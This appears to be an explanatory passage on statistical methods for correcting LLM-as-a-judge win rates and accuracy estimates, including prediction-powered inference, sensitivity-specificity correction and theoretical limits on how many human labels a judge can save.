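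Suppose the judge picks A on 56% of 9,500 unlabelled pairs. On 500 labelled pairs, people pick A on 61% and the judge on 57%. The corrected win rate is 56 + (61 − 57) = 60%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the labelled pairs are a random sample.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, however. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

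win rate = (human average on the n pairs) + λ × (judge's average on the N pairs − judge's average on the n pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ rises with the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If Llama-70B's accuracy is 81% whichever model people prefer, and the win rate is near one half, the best λ is about 0.59 and the estimate is 60.4%.

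With 500 human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. The tuned correction reduces it to 3.5 points, which would take about 790 human labels without the correction. Abstention with review takes 4,170 labels and could still leave a bias of up to 5.8 points. If only the average matters, labelling a random sample takes far fewer human labels than reviewing every uncertain pair.

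A third method, from medical testing, is the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of pairs it gets right when people prefer A, and its specificity q₀, the share it gets right when people prefer B:

win rate = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p̂ is the judge's raw win rate for A. With q₀ = q₁ = 0.81 and p̂ = 0.56, the result is 59.7%. The raw figure is lower because a judge's errors tend to pull a win rate towards 50%.

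### When corrected judging beats human labels alone

The people who label the calibration pairs could simply label test pairs instead, and their average would need no correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at ICML 2026, works out when the corrected judge is more precise for the same number of human labels. It assumes that the judge can evaluate an unlimited number of further items. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the true win rate must lie within

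1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

The square root exists only if q is at least about 0.854. Below that, human labels alone are more precise at every win rate. A judge with q = 0.9 improves precision for win rates between 17% and 83%.

The paper places seven judges on this scale, using Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other chatbots. None qualifies, though Claude Opus 4.6 is among those that come closer. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini does qualify on AlpacaEval, where the task is to estimate GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the items as well as the judge.

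Better judges may not change the result for Chatbot Arena, because single votes are noisy. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would match about 84% of votes, based on Jung and colleagues' panel figures and the 31.8% coverage of their cascade. That is just under the 85.4% required. Such a judge would probably match a larger share of votes in comparisons with Alpaca-13B, since a weak model makes more of the choices obvious.

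The result also depends on the method used to correct the judge's errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has strictly smaller variance in large samples than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. They also showed that, for verdicts with two outcomes, no method can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference under their assumptions.

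The next table uses these variance formulas to show how many labels in a human-only evaluation each human label is worth when used with the judge. It assumes a true win rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions and an unlimited number of judged pairs. A value below 1 means the team would do better to ignore the judge.

| Judge's agreement with people | Sensitivity and specificity | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
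|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 81% | 0.62 | 1.32 | 1.62 |
| 85.4% | 1.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 95% | 4.26 | 5.00 | 5.26 |

At Llama-70B's 81% agreement, the first correction gives 62% as much information as the human labels alone, while the tuned one gives 162% as much. The gap is always 100 percentage points because the first correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, while the tuned one also uses what they directly show about the win rate.

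One advantage of the correction by sensitivity and specificity is that it remains valid in large samples when A wins more often in the new data than in the calibration data, as long as the judge's accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same. The revised version of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* accepts that other methods can be more precise but defends the correction for this reason. In its simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased under such a shift. A team that can draw a random sample from the current batch avoids this problem and should generally prefer the tuned version.

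Correction can also make a ranking worse. The same paper ranks six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates over 100 random splits, with 10% of the labelled pairs used for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, and the corrected scores gave it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the bias that the correction removed. With 40% of the pairs used for calibration, the corrected scores gave the correct order in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%.

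### Why the judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. They define the sample efficiency factor as the number of labels in a human-only evaluation that each human label is worth, as in the table above. For scores with two outcomes, no unbiased method can exceed

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. However many verdicts the judge adds, this limit stays the same. The tuned correction reaches it when the number of judged items is unlimited.

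Their main theorem is that if the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels.

A judge that marks every answer as correct illustrates the condition. If the model is right on 90% of questions, this judge is right 90% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with 90% agreement makes as many errors but detects some wrong answers. If it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, each human label is worth 1.64 labels. For a model that is right half the time, the same judge would make each label worth 2.78, as in the table.

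A judge with high agreement can even save no labels. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks a random 90% of answers as correct. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its estimate of the model's accuracy is exactly right, but its verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. A developer would have to check the estimate before relying on it, and the check takes as many labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly.

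The theorem has several other conditions:

- People label a random sample. Choosing informative items can do better.
- The estimate must be unbiased.
- The judge gives one of two scores. If it gives a probability instead, a similar limit of 2 holds for prediction-powered inference, but Dorner and colleagues do not prove it for every method.
- The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model. If it makes only a fraction ε as many, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four.

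The last condition is more likely to hold for accuracy scores than for win rates. When two models are evenly matched, each wins about half the time, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The theorem's limit of 2 then does not apply, and the saving depends only on the correlation.

The factor stayed low even where the theorem did not require it to. When GPT-4 judged the six models in MT-Bench, the factor was below 2 for each. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, two-outcome verdicts gave a factor above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B raised the factor slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B as well.

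These judges date from 2024, and stronger ones will do better on models that are clearly weaker than they are. But developers most want to evaluate the newest model, and few judges will make far fewer mistakes than it does, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

### Comparing many models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison of two models can go badly wrong when a team measures the judge's errors once and reuses them for both. The correction by sensitivity and specificity has the denominator J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. If both models share the same q₀ and q₁, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore cannot change which model is ahead, and if the raw comparison is wrong, it makes the mistake look larger.

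In one of Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to mathematics questions. The true difference in accuracy was +0.3 points, but the raw verdicts gave −4.6. Dividing −4.6 by the J measured for either model gives −9 to −12 points.

On biology questions, J for the same judge was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Shared calibration gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting J for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. This requires human labels for each model's answers, so the number of labels grows with the number of models. Prediction-powered inference generally needs separate labels for each model too, but it performed much better in Fiedler's simulations when J was low.

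Public leaderboards do not choose comparisons at random. They may show new models more often, or concentrate on models that are close in rank. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned correction to this case. It weights each vote by one divided by the probability that the platform would pick that pair of models, so that frequently chosen pairs do not dominate the ranking. It also sets a separate λ for each pair.

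In large samples, adding the judge to human votes never makes this ranking less precise. Sargent and colleagues report cost reductions of up to 53% in experiments with synthetic data. Those reductions come from favouring cheaper comparisons at the same precision, so they do not mean 53% fewer human votes. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, if the judge is imperfect, the platform must keep collecting some votes on randomly chosen pairs.

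Choosing items carefully may reduce labelling by more than a factor of two. *CELEUS*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, selects the most uncertain items, uses predictions for the rest, and corrects for the selection. It reached a given precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the methods it was compared against, a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. This is consistent with the limit found by Dorner and colleagues, which assumes random sampling and compares the judge with human labels alone. The confidence intervals in *CELEUS* also remain valid if a team checks them repeatedly and stops as soon as they are narrow enough, so the team need not decide in advance how many labels to collect.
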